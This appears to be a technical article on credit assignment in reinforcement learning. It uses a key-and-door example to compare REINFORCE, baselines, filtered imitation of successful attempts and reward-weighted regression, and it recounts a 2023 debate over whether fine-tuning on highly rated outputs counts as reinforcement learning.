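# Credit assignment over time and the imitation of high-reward trajectories in reinforcement learning

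## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so as to collect more reward next time. The reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so a learning method has to determine, explicitly or implicitly, which of the many earlier actions should become more likely. Researchers call this credit assignment over time. Another procedure seems to avoid this problem by running many attempts, discarding those that scored badly, and training the program to copy the rest. Developers of language models have used both, and on simple tasks the two can compute nearly the same thing. Researchers disagree about whether they produce the same kind of model, and particularly about whether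 either one gives a model the aim of getting high reward.

### A key and a door

In a small example task, an agent (the program that acts) starts in a hall with a key in a side room and a door at the far end. It makes two choices. First, it either fetches the key or walks straight to the door. At the door, it either tries the handle or walks away. Trying the handle always opens the door if the agent has the key, and works one time in four if it doesn't, because the door is sometimes left unlocked. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise.

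Before training, the agent fetches the key half the time. Once at the door, it tries the handle 80% of the time, whether or not it has the key. In 100 attempts, on average, it fetches the key and opens the door in 40, and fetches the key but leaves without trying the handle in 10. In the 50 attempts without the key, it finds the door unlocked in 10, finds it locked in 30, and leaves without trying the handle in 10. In total, 50 of the 100 attempts succeed.

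The trainer can use this log in two obvious ways. One is to raise the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. The other is to keep only the fifty successes and train the agent to reproduce them.

We can compare the two using the vocabulary of the standard framework, the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that assigns a reward to each state and action, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The three that matter in the example are being in the hall, being at the door with the key, and being at the door without it. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each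 state. It is now usually a neural network, whose adjustable parameters are written θ. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete attempt.

The return, written G, is the total reward from a given point of a trajectory to its end. Many formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With only two steps, discounting is unnecessary, so γ is 1 here. The objective is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return, where "expected" means averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the world.

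The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. At the door with the key, V is 0.8, since the agent tries the handle eight times in ten and always succeeds when it does. At the door without the key, V is 0.8 times 0.25, or 0.2. In the hall, the agent has an even chance of reaching the door with or without the key, so V is 0.5, which agrees with the fifty successes in a hundred. The action value, Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

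| State | Action | Probability | Q | V of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall | fetch the key | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| In the hall | go straight to the door | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| At the door with the key | try the handle | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| At the door with the key | wander off | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| At the door without the key | try the handle | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | +0.05 |
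| At the door without the key | wander off | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

All of these numbers depend on the current policy. Fetching the key has an action value of 0.8 rather than 1 because this agent sometimes walks away from a door it could have opened. If it stopped doing that, the action value would rise to 1, even though the key would be the same.

### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning is the older of the copying methods. It takes a record of states and the actions that someone, typically a human expert, took in them, and trains the policy to make each recorded action more probable in its state. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train a network to label photographs. It does not use reward, and the result depends on how good the expert was.

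Filtered imitation uses the agent's own better attempts in place of expert demonstrations. The trainer samples trajectories from the current policy, scores them, and runs behaviour cloning on those that scored well. It can then repeat the cycle with the improved policy. The reward is used only to decide which trajectories to keep. People who work on language models often call this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it is also known as "success conditioning".

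Imitating the successful attempts works well on the key-and-door log. Forty of the fifty successes include the key, so a policy that copies them exactly will fetch the key 80 percent of the time instead of 50. It will also always try the handle, because every successful attempt did. The policy succeeds whenever it has the key and a quarter of the time without it, so one round raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. A second round would raise the share of key-fetching to about 94 percent. No step computes whether the key helped. The ten lucky successes without the key entered the training set with the same weight as the other forty, and had less influence only because there were fewer of them.

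### The REINFORCE update

Policy-gradient methods start from a different place. They treat expected return as a function of the parameters θ and move θ in the direction that raises it. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lays it out in three steps: sample a complete trajectory with the current policy, compute the return G from each time step onward, and then update

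$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t$$

Here α is a step size. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable in the state where the agent took it. At each step of the trajectory, the update moves the parameters in this direction by an amount proportional to the return that followed the action.

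No term in the formula describes how keys or doors work. The trainer needs only to run the policy and observe the rewards, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) classes REINFORCE as a Monte Carlo algorithm because it estimates returns by playing whole episodes to the end. The guide also describes the update as "reward-weighted maximum likelihood", which shows how similar it is to copying. The update is supervised learning in which the labels are the agent's own actions, each weighted by how well things turned out. If the only weights are 1 and 0, this looks much like keeping some attempts and discarding others.

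In this example of a single update, each state has one parameter θ, and the agent takes the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). In the hall, θ = 0, so the agent fetches the key with probability 0.5. At the door with the key, θ = 1.39, so it tries the handle with probability 0.8. The gradient of the log-probability of the action taken is 1 − p if the agent took the better action and −p if it took the other one.

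Suppose that in the sampled attempt the agent fetches the key, tries the handle, and the door opens. The return from both steps is 1. With α set to 1 (far too large for real use, but it keeps the changes visible), the hall parameter moves from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of fetching the key rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The parameter at the door moves from 1.39 to 1.59, and the probability of trying the handle rises from 0.80 to 0.83. The update does not measure which action mattered more. The changes differ in size only because the agent was already likely to try the handle.

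Now suppose that in the sampled attempt the agent skips the key and, by luck, finds the door unlocked. The return is again 1, but this time the hall parameter moves by −0.5, and the probability of fetching the key drops to 0.38. This update is in the wrong direction, but on average forty attempts in a hundred move the parameter up by 0.5 and only ten move it down by 0.5, so the expected movement is 0.15 per attempt towards the key. Plain REINFORCE assigns credit between the choice of the key and the choice at the door only because correct updates outnumber wrong ones over many attempts.

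### Which rewards should count

The formula above multiplies each action by the return from its own time step onward, not by the total for the episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls this the causality trick. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so that reward should not be included in the action's update.

Counting only the rewards that come after an action makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end. It matters once the designer adds a bonus, say 0.5 for picking up the key. Suppose the agent fetches the key, collects the bonus, and then wanders off, for an episode total of 0.5. If we weight both actions by that total, the update makes wandering off more likely, and the probability of trying the handle falls from 0.80 to 0.73. But the agent already had the bonus when it reached the door and would have kept it either way. If we count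 only later rewards, the return from wandering off is 0 and the parameter does not change.

Dropping the earlier reward changes nothing on average. At the door with the key the agent tries the handle with probability 0.8, where the gradient is 0.2, and wanders off with probability 0.2, where the gradient is −0.8. Multiply both by the same 0.5 and add them up with their probabilities, and the result is 0.08 minus 0.08. This holds in general, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must sum to 1:

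$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The policy cannot make one action more likely without making others less likely. Any quantity that is the same whichever action the agent takes therefore cancels out on average. It still adds noise to each update, which is the reason to remove it.

The same identity permits a more useful subtraction. A baseline, b(s), is a reference value that depends on the state but not on the action. Multiplying the gradient by G − b(s) instead of G leaves the expected update unchanged. Williams noted in 1992 that baselines introduce no bias, as *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) recounts. The 2013 paper analyses their effect on the variance, the scatter of individual updates around their average. Variance is the main problem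 with REINFORCE, whose estimates are right on average but so noisy that learning can be slow.

The usual baseline is V. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the practical reason: V and Q tend to be of similar size, so the difference between them, called the advantage, is small and the steps stay modest. The 2026 tutorial gives a more intuitive argument in terms of easy and difficult states. Opening the door is expected with the key in hand and surprising without it, but multiplying both by 1 treats them as equally surprising.

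In the hall V is 0.5, and the arithmetic is short:

- Without a baseline, an attempt moves the hall parameter by +0.5 in forty cases out of a hundred, by −0.5 in ten, and not at all in the fifty failures. The average is 0.15 and the variance 0.1025.
- With 0.5 subtracted from the return, an attempt moves it by +0.25 in eighty cases and by −0.25 in twenty. The average is still 0.15. The variance is 0.04.

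The baseline has removed about three fifths of the variance without reducing accuracy. It also lets the policy learn from failures. An attempt that skips the key and meets a locked door now has a return of 0 − 0.5, and this negative value makes the policy less likely to skip the key, whereas before the attempt had no effect.

A poor baseline can increase the variance. Subtracting 5 instead of 0.5 leaves the average at 0.15 but raises the variance to about 5.1. A more elaborate baseline does not necessarily help either. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports, citing 2018 work by Tucker and colleagues, that letting the baseline depend on the action as well has not reduced variance in practice.

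The true advantage of an action differs from the estimate that the update uses. The advantage of fetching the key is +0.3, which is the average of G − V for that action over many attempts. In any one attempt, G − V is +0.5 if the agent went on to open the door and −0.5 if it did not. An attempt in which the agent fetched the key and then wandered off therefore counts against fetching the key.

### The credit assignment problem

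Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961, before any of these methods existed. The 2023 survey quotes him as writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". A learning procedure has to distribute the credit for the success among those decisions. Chess is the standard example. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a chess policy that receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Plain REINFORCE, applied to one won game, makes every move the policy played in that game more likely, including the blunders.

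Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem as learning the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because, with unlimited attempts, the effects of chance would average out and the influence of each action would become clear. In real training, attempts are limited and feedback is late and noisy. Pignatelli and colleagues see the difficulty as telling results that came from good decisions apart from results that happened by chance. Their survey covers credit over time and leaves out two related problems that are also called credit assignment: dividing credit among the parameters of a network, and dividing it among several agents that act together.

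They illustrate the idea with a small grid. The agent can choose between two actions in every state, one square carries a reward of 1, and the first action alone decides whether the agent will reach it. An ideal method would give that action all the credit and the later ones none. If the agent reaches the square, REINFORCE without a baseline weights every action by 1, including the irrelevant ones, and the error cancels only over later attempts. With V as the baseline, the irrelevant actions immediately get a weight of 0, because the outcome is certain after the first move and V already equals the return of 1. A good estimate of V therefore reduces noise and also marks the point in the trajectory at which the outcome was settled. But the agent must first learn V from the same limited experience.

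According to the survey, the field still has no formula for credit after sixty years of work on the problem, and the mathematics of credit is poorly understood. Most methods use action values as a stand-in. The informal definitions that the survey collects agree in spirit but differ in direction. Some look forward from an action to its effect on future rewards, while others look back from an observed outcome to how much each past action contributed to it. In the key-and-door task, the two directions can lead to different judgments of the same action. Looking forward, going to the door without the key is a bad choice, with an advantage of −0.3. Looking back from a lucky success, it is part of what happened on the way to the reward, so a filter that keeps successes will keep it.

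### The exchange of 2023

The question of whether copying good attempts counts as reinforcement learning, and whether the answer matters, came up in a debate about the impact of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a language model on reward that comes from human raters, either directly or through a learned model of their preferences. In late January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of that work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. Commenters argued over how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF could explain, and cited two OpenAI models of the time as evidence.

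One of these, text-davinci-003, had gone through RLHF in the narrow sense, meaning that OpenAI trained it against a reward model with PPO, a policy-gradient method. OpenAI appeared to have trained the other, text-davinci-002, with FeedME, a form of filtered imitation that uses supervised fine-tuning on the model outputs human reviewers rated highest. One commenter said that a broad use of "RLHF" would cover FeedME too. When somebody objected that FeedME involved only supervised training, the commenter replied that the difference was terminological and that fine-tuning on highly rated outputs is a type of reinforcement learning.

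Another participant disagreed, arguing that supervised fine-tuning lacks credit assignment over time and therefore does not teach a model "to actually aim towards high-reward states". The claim about credit assignment concerns the algorithm and can be checked against its equations. The claim about what the trained model aims for does not follow from it without a further argument about how training shapes a model's aims.

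The commenter who had defended the broad usage narrowed it in reply. Fine-tuning on demonstrations by human experts would not count. The process must be a loop in which the model produces a batch of attempts, somebody labels them with rewards, the model learns to imitate the best ones, and the cycle repeats. The commenter maintained that this process does aim the model towards high reward and that it closely resembles the online decision transformer, which researchers usually class as reinforcement learning. In the key-and-door example, a single round of filtering raised the success rate from 0.5 to 0.85 without estimating V or Q. This supports a modest version of the commenter's claim, but it does not show that the agent would look for a key in a house it had never seen.

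The objector then gave two requirements for "central" reinforcement learning. First, reward in a state should make the policy more likely to reach that state in general, not only by the path that led there. Second, small differences in reward should be able to produce large differences in behaviour, because training ends in the policy with the highest expected reward. By this standard the clearest cases are Q-learning, which learns action values and prefers the action with the highest value, and actor-critic methods, which train a policy with the help of a learned value function. The objector called REINFORCE's credit assignment "very dumb", but described the method as "like 75% RL" because it does eventually concentrate on the best policy.

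That concession weakens the original objection. If poor credit assignment disqualifies filtered imitation, it also counts against REINFORCE, the method textbooks use to introduce policy gradients. In the worked example, too, both methods raise the probability of every action the agent took in a single successful attempt.

The objector's view on concentration depended on how attempts are filtered. If the model learns to imitate every attempt above some pass mark, it will never do better than a typical passing attempt. Opening the door in ten seconds and opening it in a minute count equally as passes, so the training doesn't favour the faster attempt. The objector likened this to online imitation learning, which people do not call reinforcement learning. If instead an attempt's chance of a high rating rises with its true reward, repeating the procedure often enough should end up producing only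 the best attempts. That felt to the objector much more like reinforcement learning.

After admitting that it all felt a bit fuzzy, the objector proposed to stop arguing about the label and keep three traits apart:

- **Online data.** The model trains on attempts that it has produced itself, and goes on producing new ones as it changes. Training is on-policy, in the stricter term, when all the attempts come from the current version of the policy.
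- **Credit by state** ("state-wise credit assignment"). Reward in a state makes the policy more likely to reach that state by any route, including routes that never earned a reward.
- **Convergence to a sharp optimum.** With enough training the policy settles on the behaviour with the highest expected reward, even if the runner-up is only slightly worse.

The objector kept one claim from the old argument, that anything with credit by state is definitely reinforcement learning. The two argued hardest about credit by state. The defender doubted that Q-learning had this trait while REINFORCE and FeedME lacked it, and they exchanged two small examples about routes to a rewarded state before agreeing on a difference. Even then, the objector was unsure how much the difference would matter in more complex environments, and wondered whether "credit by state" was just a new name for the ability to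 learn from old, offline data.

The exchange pays less attention to the word "aim" than to the algorithms. It comes closest to defining the word in the objector's first requirement, which is that a policy reach rewarded states by more than one path. This requirement concerns behaviour, and a model could meet it without having any notion of reward.

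## What imitation of successful trajectories computes

In the 2023 exchange, the objector argued that fine-tuning on good attempts lacks credit assignment over time. When the reward is only pass or fail, we can test this claim by deriving the exact policy that fine-tuning produces. The derivation takes one application of Bayes' rule, and the result contains both Q and V, even though the procedure estimates neither.

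### The policy that exact imitation learns

Consider filtered imitation under ideal conditions. The trainer has unlimited attempts from the old policy, π₀, discards every failure, and fits a new policy flexible enough to match what remains. In each state, the new policy then takes each action as often as the successful attempts took it there. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls the result the success-conditioned policy and writes it π₊. It is the probability of an action given the state and given that the attempt ended in success, so Bayes' rule gives

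$$\pi_+(a\mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The last step only renames the terms. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then V, the expected return from a state, is the probability of succeeding from that state. Q is the probability of succeeding after taking a particular action in that state.

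For the key-and-door log, the formula gives the same policy as counting the fifty successes did. In the hall, fetching the key had probability 0.5, its Q was 0.8 and V was 0.5, so its new probability is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. At the door, the new probability of trying the handle is 0.8 × 1 / 0.8 = 1 with the key and 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.2 = 1 without it.

Imitating successful trajectories is already a form of credit assignment. An action gains probability if it made success more likely than the old policy's average choice in that state, and loses probability if it made success less likely. The trainer never computes this comparison, because keeping only successful trajectories raises the share of actions that lead to success more often. In the grid where the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward, every later action has Q equal to V, so exact imitation leaves its probability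 unchanged. With a small batch, the policy will also copy whatever irrelevant moves happened to occur in it.

Q is at most 1, so by this formula one round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. This limit is 2 in a state from which the old policy succeeds half the time, and 100 in a state from which it succeeds one time in a hundred. An action that the old policy never takes stays at probability zero.

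### How much one round gains

Since Q is V plus the advantage A, the ratio Q/V equals 1 + A/V. We can use this to find the average advantage of the new policy's choices, judged by the old policy's values:

$$\sum_a \pi_+(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) + \frac{1}{V(s)}\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)^2$$

The first sum on the right is zero because advantages average to zero under the policy that defines them. The second is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The new policy's choices are therefore at least as good on average as the old policy's in every state. A standard result from dynamic programming extends this from single choices to whole attempts, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

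Russo also found that three quantities are equal in every state. One is the relative improvement, meaning the average advantage above divided by V. Another is the size of the change in the policy, which he measures with the χ² divergence: for each action, square the change in probability, divide by the old probability, and add up. The last is what he calls action-influence, the variance of Q over the old policy's choices divided by the square of its mean. It is large when the choice of action makes a big difference to the chance of success. In the hall, the three calculations are:

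- Relative improvement: (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.36.
- Size of the change: 0.3² / 0.5 + 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.36.
- Action-influence: Q is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.3 and its mean 0.5, and (0.3 / 0.5)² = 0.36.

This relative improvement counts only the current choice and assumes that the agent follows the old policy afterwards. The full gain is usually larger, because later choices improve too. The key-and-door agent went from 0.5 to 0.85, a rise of 70 percent. In Russo's exact formula, the full gain is the sum over states of the expected number of visits under the new policy times the old V times the action-influence. The hall contributes 1 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. The door with the key contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16, and the door without it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01. The total is 0.35. About half comes from fetching the key more often, and nearly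 all the rest comes from no longer walking away with the key in hand.

The equality lets a trainer gauge the improvement from the change in the policy, which can be computed during training from the action probabilities of the two models. A trainer who doesn't estimate Q can't measure the action-influence directly, and would otherwise have to run the new policy to learn how much it improved. If fitting the successes hardly changed the policy, the round achieved little. Russo leaves open how well this diagnostic works in large-scale training, where the fit is never exact.

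His example of a round that achieves little uses a slot machine with two arms. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. After one exact round, the policy pulls arm 1 with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505, which raises its success rate to 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so the round achieves 1% of the possible gain. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, which equals the relative gain in success rate.

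Repeating the round eventually concentrates the policy on arm 2. Each exact round multiplies the odds of arm 2 against arm 1 by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so arm 2 reaches a probability of 75% after 55 rounds and 99% after about 230. In a batch of 1,000 successes, chance shifts arm 2's share by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, while the true shift in the first round is half a point. REINFORCE is also slow here, because its expected update is proportional to the same small difference between the arms. A method that estimated both success rates and always chose the arm with the higher one would switch to arm 2 at once, given enough data to tell them apart.

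Russo describes success conditioning as a cautious method and proves that it exactly solves a trust-region problem, which is to find the largest improvement within a limit on how far the policy may move. Trust-region methods such as TRPO and its successor PPO address problems of the same kind. In Russo's version, the χ² divergence measures how far the policy moves, and the action-influence sets the limit. The χ² divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions very heavily. Under a fixed limit, an action's probability can rise from δ only to the order of √δ, whereas a limit on the more common forward KL divergence would let it rise to the order of 1/log(1/δ). For a one-in-a-million action, ignoring constants, the maximum probabilities are about 0.001 under χ² and 0.07 under KL.

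This caution largely doesn't apply when success depends only on the agent's own choices, as it does for a language model answering a question. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing outside the model is random. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, the success-conditioned policy produces exactly the texts that passed, in the same proportions. One round of exact imitation would bring the pass rate on that question to 100 percent. The key-and-door agent stops at 85 percent because the successful log contains ten unlocked doors, and the agent can copy its own actions but not the state of the lock.

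Real training falls short of the ideal because the successes are few and the fit is imperfect. For tasks without outside randomness, Russo shows that the success rate falls short by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is how far the imitation loss on successful attempts exceeds its minimum. For example, an excess of 0.02 puts the success rate at most ten percentage points below the ideal.

### The first step of imitation is a REINFORCE step

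So far the new policy has gone all the way to π₊. A real trainer moves towards it by gradient steps, and the first of them coincides with a policy-gradient update. Russo's Lemma 5.1 states this, and the proof is short. Let ρ be the success rate of the old policy, with parameters θ₀, and let R be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure. The imitation loss is the average negative log-probability of the actions in successful attempts:

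$$\ell(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\ \Big|\ R=1\Big] = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[R\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second form holds because averaging over the successes alone is the same as multiplying every attempt by R, averaging over all of them, and dividing by the fraction that succeeded. Now differentiate, and evaluate the result at the parameters that produced the data:

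$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta)\Big|_{\theta_0} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\Big|_{\theta_0} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\, \rho(\pi_\theta)\Big|_{\theta_0}$$

The middle expectation is the REINFORCE update for a reward that comes only at the end. It equals the gradient of the success rate only if the policy being updated also generated the attempts, which is true at θ₀ but generally not after the first step.

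The results from the hall example match this. REINFORCE moved the hall parameter by an average of 0.15 over all hundred attempts. Over the fifty successes alone, the average was 0.3, which is 0.15 divided by the success rate of 0.5.

The two procedures therefore differ in how often they collect new attempts. Filtered imitation freezes the old policy, collects a batch and takes many steps towards the target π₊. REINFORCE takes one step, discards the batch and starts again with a slightly different target. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, had earlier described REINFORCE as a single gradient step towards the old policy multiplied by Q/V, for any positive returns, not just pass and fail. They also proved that any policy closer to the target than the old policy is, by their measure of distance, has a higher expected return, so training can stop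 before reaching the target and still improve the policy.

On a single task, the factor 1/ρ only makes the step larger. It can matter when the model trains on many questions of different difficulty. If the trainer pools all correct answers, easy questions supply most of them, and the first step is again the REINFORCE step for the average pass rate. If the trainer collects the same number of correct answers for every question, each question has its own factor. The gradient is doubled for a question with a pass rate of 0.5 and multiplied by 100 for one with a pass rate of 0.01. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that this version follows the gradient of the average logarithm of the pass rate, while plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of the average pass rate.

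Collecting the same number of correct answers for every question takes many attempts when correct answers are rare. To reduce sampling, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making a fixed number of attempts per question and averaging the gradient over the successful ones. The expected update then lies between those of the two objectives. With 16 attempts per question, the factors in the example are 2 and about 15, and the second approaches 100 as the number of attempts grows.

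Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the pass rate as a likelihood, by analogy with supervised learning, and presents ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to the proper objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the pass rate. They point out that the analogy with maximum likelihood breaks down when a question has several correct answers, and that under every increasing rescaling, a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum by putting all its probability on correct answers. This argument establishes where training would end with unlimited capacity and compute, but not which questions a limited model learns first, which the logarithm's emphasis on hard questions is meant to change.

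### Where the procedures part

Reusing old data is the most basic difference. Suppose the trainer keeps the hundred key-and-door attempts and continues to update the hall parameter with them. The table shows its average movement per attempt as the probability of fetching the key rises, with behaviour at the door held fixed.

| Probability of fetching the key | Imitating the old successes | REINFORCE on fresh attempts | Old attempts with a baseline of 0.5 |
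|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.054 | 0.15 |

All three start at 0.15. Imitation stops at 0.8, because the policy then matches the successful attempts, and it would pull a policy at 0.9 back down. REINFORCE on fresh attempts continues towards 1. Imitation can improve further only if the trainer collects a new batch, but it can use each batch for many steps without correction, because the old successes define its target. Russo regards this as a practical advantage, because generating and scoring new attempts often takes far more resources than extra training on existing ones.

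Filtered imitation discards failed attempts, whereas REINFORCE with a baseline learns from them by giving them negative weights. The baseline's effect depends on whether the attempts are fresh, meaning sampled from the current policy. If they are, the baseline reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value.

This guarantee fails on reused attempts, as the last column shows. The baseline cancels out on average only when the attempts come from the current policy. With old attempts, it changes the direction of learning. The movement stays at 0.15 however far the policy has gone, so the parameter climbs without limit. Here it happens to climb towards the better action, but in a batch where the better action happened to earn less reward, the same update would drive that action's probability to zero. Policy-gradient methods that reuse data therefore need a correction, such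 as reweighting each attempt by how likely the current policy is to produce it, or a limit on how far the policy can move.

GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht showed that the division does more than reduce noise. Unlike the subtraction, it changes which function of the pass rate the method maximizes.

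Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that discarding the failures and training only on rewarded samples was competitive with GRPO and PPO in language-model reasoning.

The remaining difference is that REINFORCE can multiply each attempt by any number, while a filter can only keep or discard it. Russo shows how a filter can use graded scores between 0 and 1. The trainer keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its score, so an attempt scored 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being kept. The expected success rate is then the expected score, and all the results for pass and fail apply to it. In the limit of many attempts, this is the same as keeping every attempt and weighting it by its score. The more common practice is to keep every attempt above a pass mark, which loses information that further training cannot recover.

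### The ceiling under a fixed pass mark

A model can give three answers to a question. A good answer scores 0.9 and has a starting probability of 0.6. The best answer scores 1.0 and has a starting probability of 0.1. A poor answer scores 0.2 and has a starting probability of 0.3. The average score at the start is 0.70.

With a pass mark of 0.8, the good and the best answer both pass. One exact round removes the poor answer and divides its probability between the other two in their old ratio of six to one, which gives 86% and 14%. The average score rises to 0.91. Every attempt passes from then on, so the successful attempts have the same distribution as all attempts, and further rounds don't change the policy.

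This ceiling comes from the pass mark, not from copying. REINFORCE with the same pass/fail reward also stops once every answer passes, because both remaining answers then have an advantage of zero. Davis and Recht's analysis implies that any split of probability between passing answers is optimal under a pass/fail reward.

If the trainer weights attempts by their scores instead, each round multiplies the odds of the best answer against the good one by 1.0/0.9. The best answer overtakes the good one after about 17 rounds and reaches 99% probability after 61. The policy gradient on the raw scores also keeps raising the probability of the best answer. Where training with the fixed pass mark stalls, the average score is about 0.914, so the best answer has an advantage of +0.086 and the good one −0.014.

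Raising the pass mark each round also gets the policy past the ceiling, and much faster. Suppose an answer has to beat the current policy's average score to pass. In the first round the mark is 0.70, and the policy moves to 86% and 14%, as before. In the second round the mark is 0.914, so only the best answer passes and its probability rises to 100%.

| Round | Fixed pass mark of 0.8 | Weighting by score | Pass mark at the current average |
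|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 32% | 100% |
| 61 | 14% | 99% | 100% |

*Probability of the best answer after each round of exact training.*

Keeping the top tenth of attempts in every batch works in much the same way, since the cutoff score rises as the policy improves. A high cutoff speeds up learning but leaves few attempts to learn from, and where scores depend partly on chance, it can select lucky attempts over good ones.

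The calculation supports the distinction the objector drew in 2023 between a fixed pass mark and selection by true reward, and it shows that weighted imitation belongs with the policy gradient. Updates also differ in how strongly they favor the best outcome. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), following Ghosh and colleagues, describes a family of updates that multiply the old probability of an action by Q raised to the power 1/α. Setting α to 1 gives the target of REINFORCE, and letting α shrink towards 0 gives Q-learning, which puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q. Setting α to 1/2 squares the scores, and the best answer in the example would then reach 99% after 31 rounds instead of 61.

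### Earlier versions of the update

Weighted imitation of one's own attempts is much older than language models. Geoffrey Hinton proposed a version in 1989 called the "relative payoff procedure". In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) described conditions under which the procedure is guaranteed to raise the mean return even when it changes the parameters greatly. Ordinary gradient ascent has no such guarantee for large steps.

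The proof relates the procedure to expectation-maximization, a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. In this reading, success is the observation and the actions that led to it are hidden. The first step computes how probable each course of action is, given that the attempt succeeded, and the second fits the policy to those probabilities. With pass/fail rewards and exact fitting, the two steps together give π₀ × Q/V.

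Peters and Schaal applied the idea to robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). Their method uses regression to fit the policy to the robot's own actions, weighting each action by the immediate reward that followed. This was appealing because a physical robot cannot try out policies at random. For longer tasks, the return replaces the immediate reward.

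The first proof that repeated rounds of the procedure reach the best policy came much later, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021). The proof assumes no function approximation, so it does not cover neural networks, in which changing the behaviour in one state affects the behaviour in others.

A finite batch can also miss the best answer. In the three-answer example, the best answer starts with a probability of 10%, so a batch of 20 attempts has a 12% chance of not containing it. A policy that copied such a batch exactly would never give that answer again. Russo notes more generally that success conditioning has no forced exploration, so progress could stall if the policy collapses too early. He lists the convergence of repeated rounds as an open problem.

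### When imitating past successes makes a policy worse

The guarantee that a round never lowers the success rate is relative to the policy that generated the data. This causes a problem when a single agent learns several goals. Researchers often train such agents by relabelling, which means treating each attempt as a successful demonstration of how to reach whatever outcome it reached. They use these demonstrations to train a policy that takes the desired outcome as an input. An attempt that aimed for the kitchen but ended in the garage becomes a demonstration of how to reach the garage, so every attempt can be used for training.

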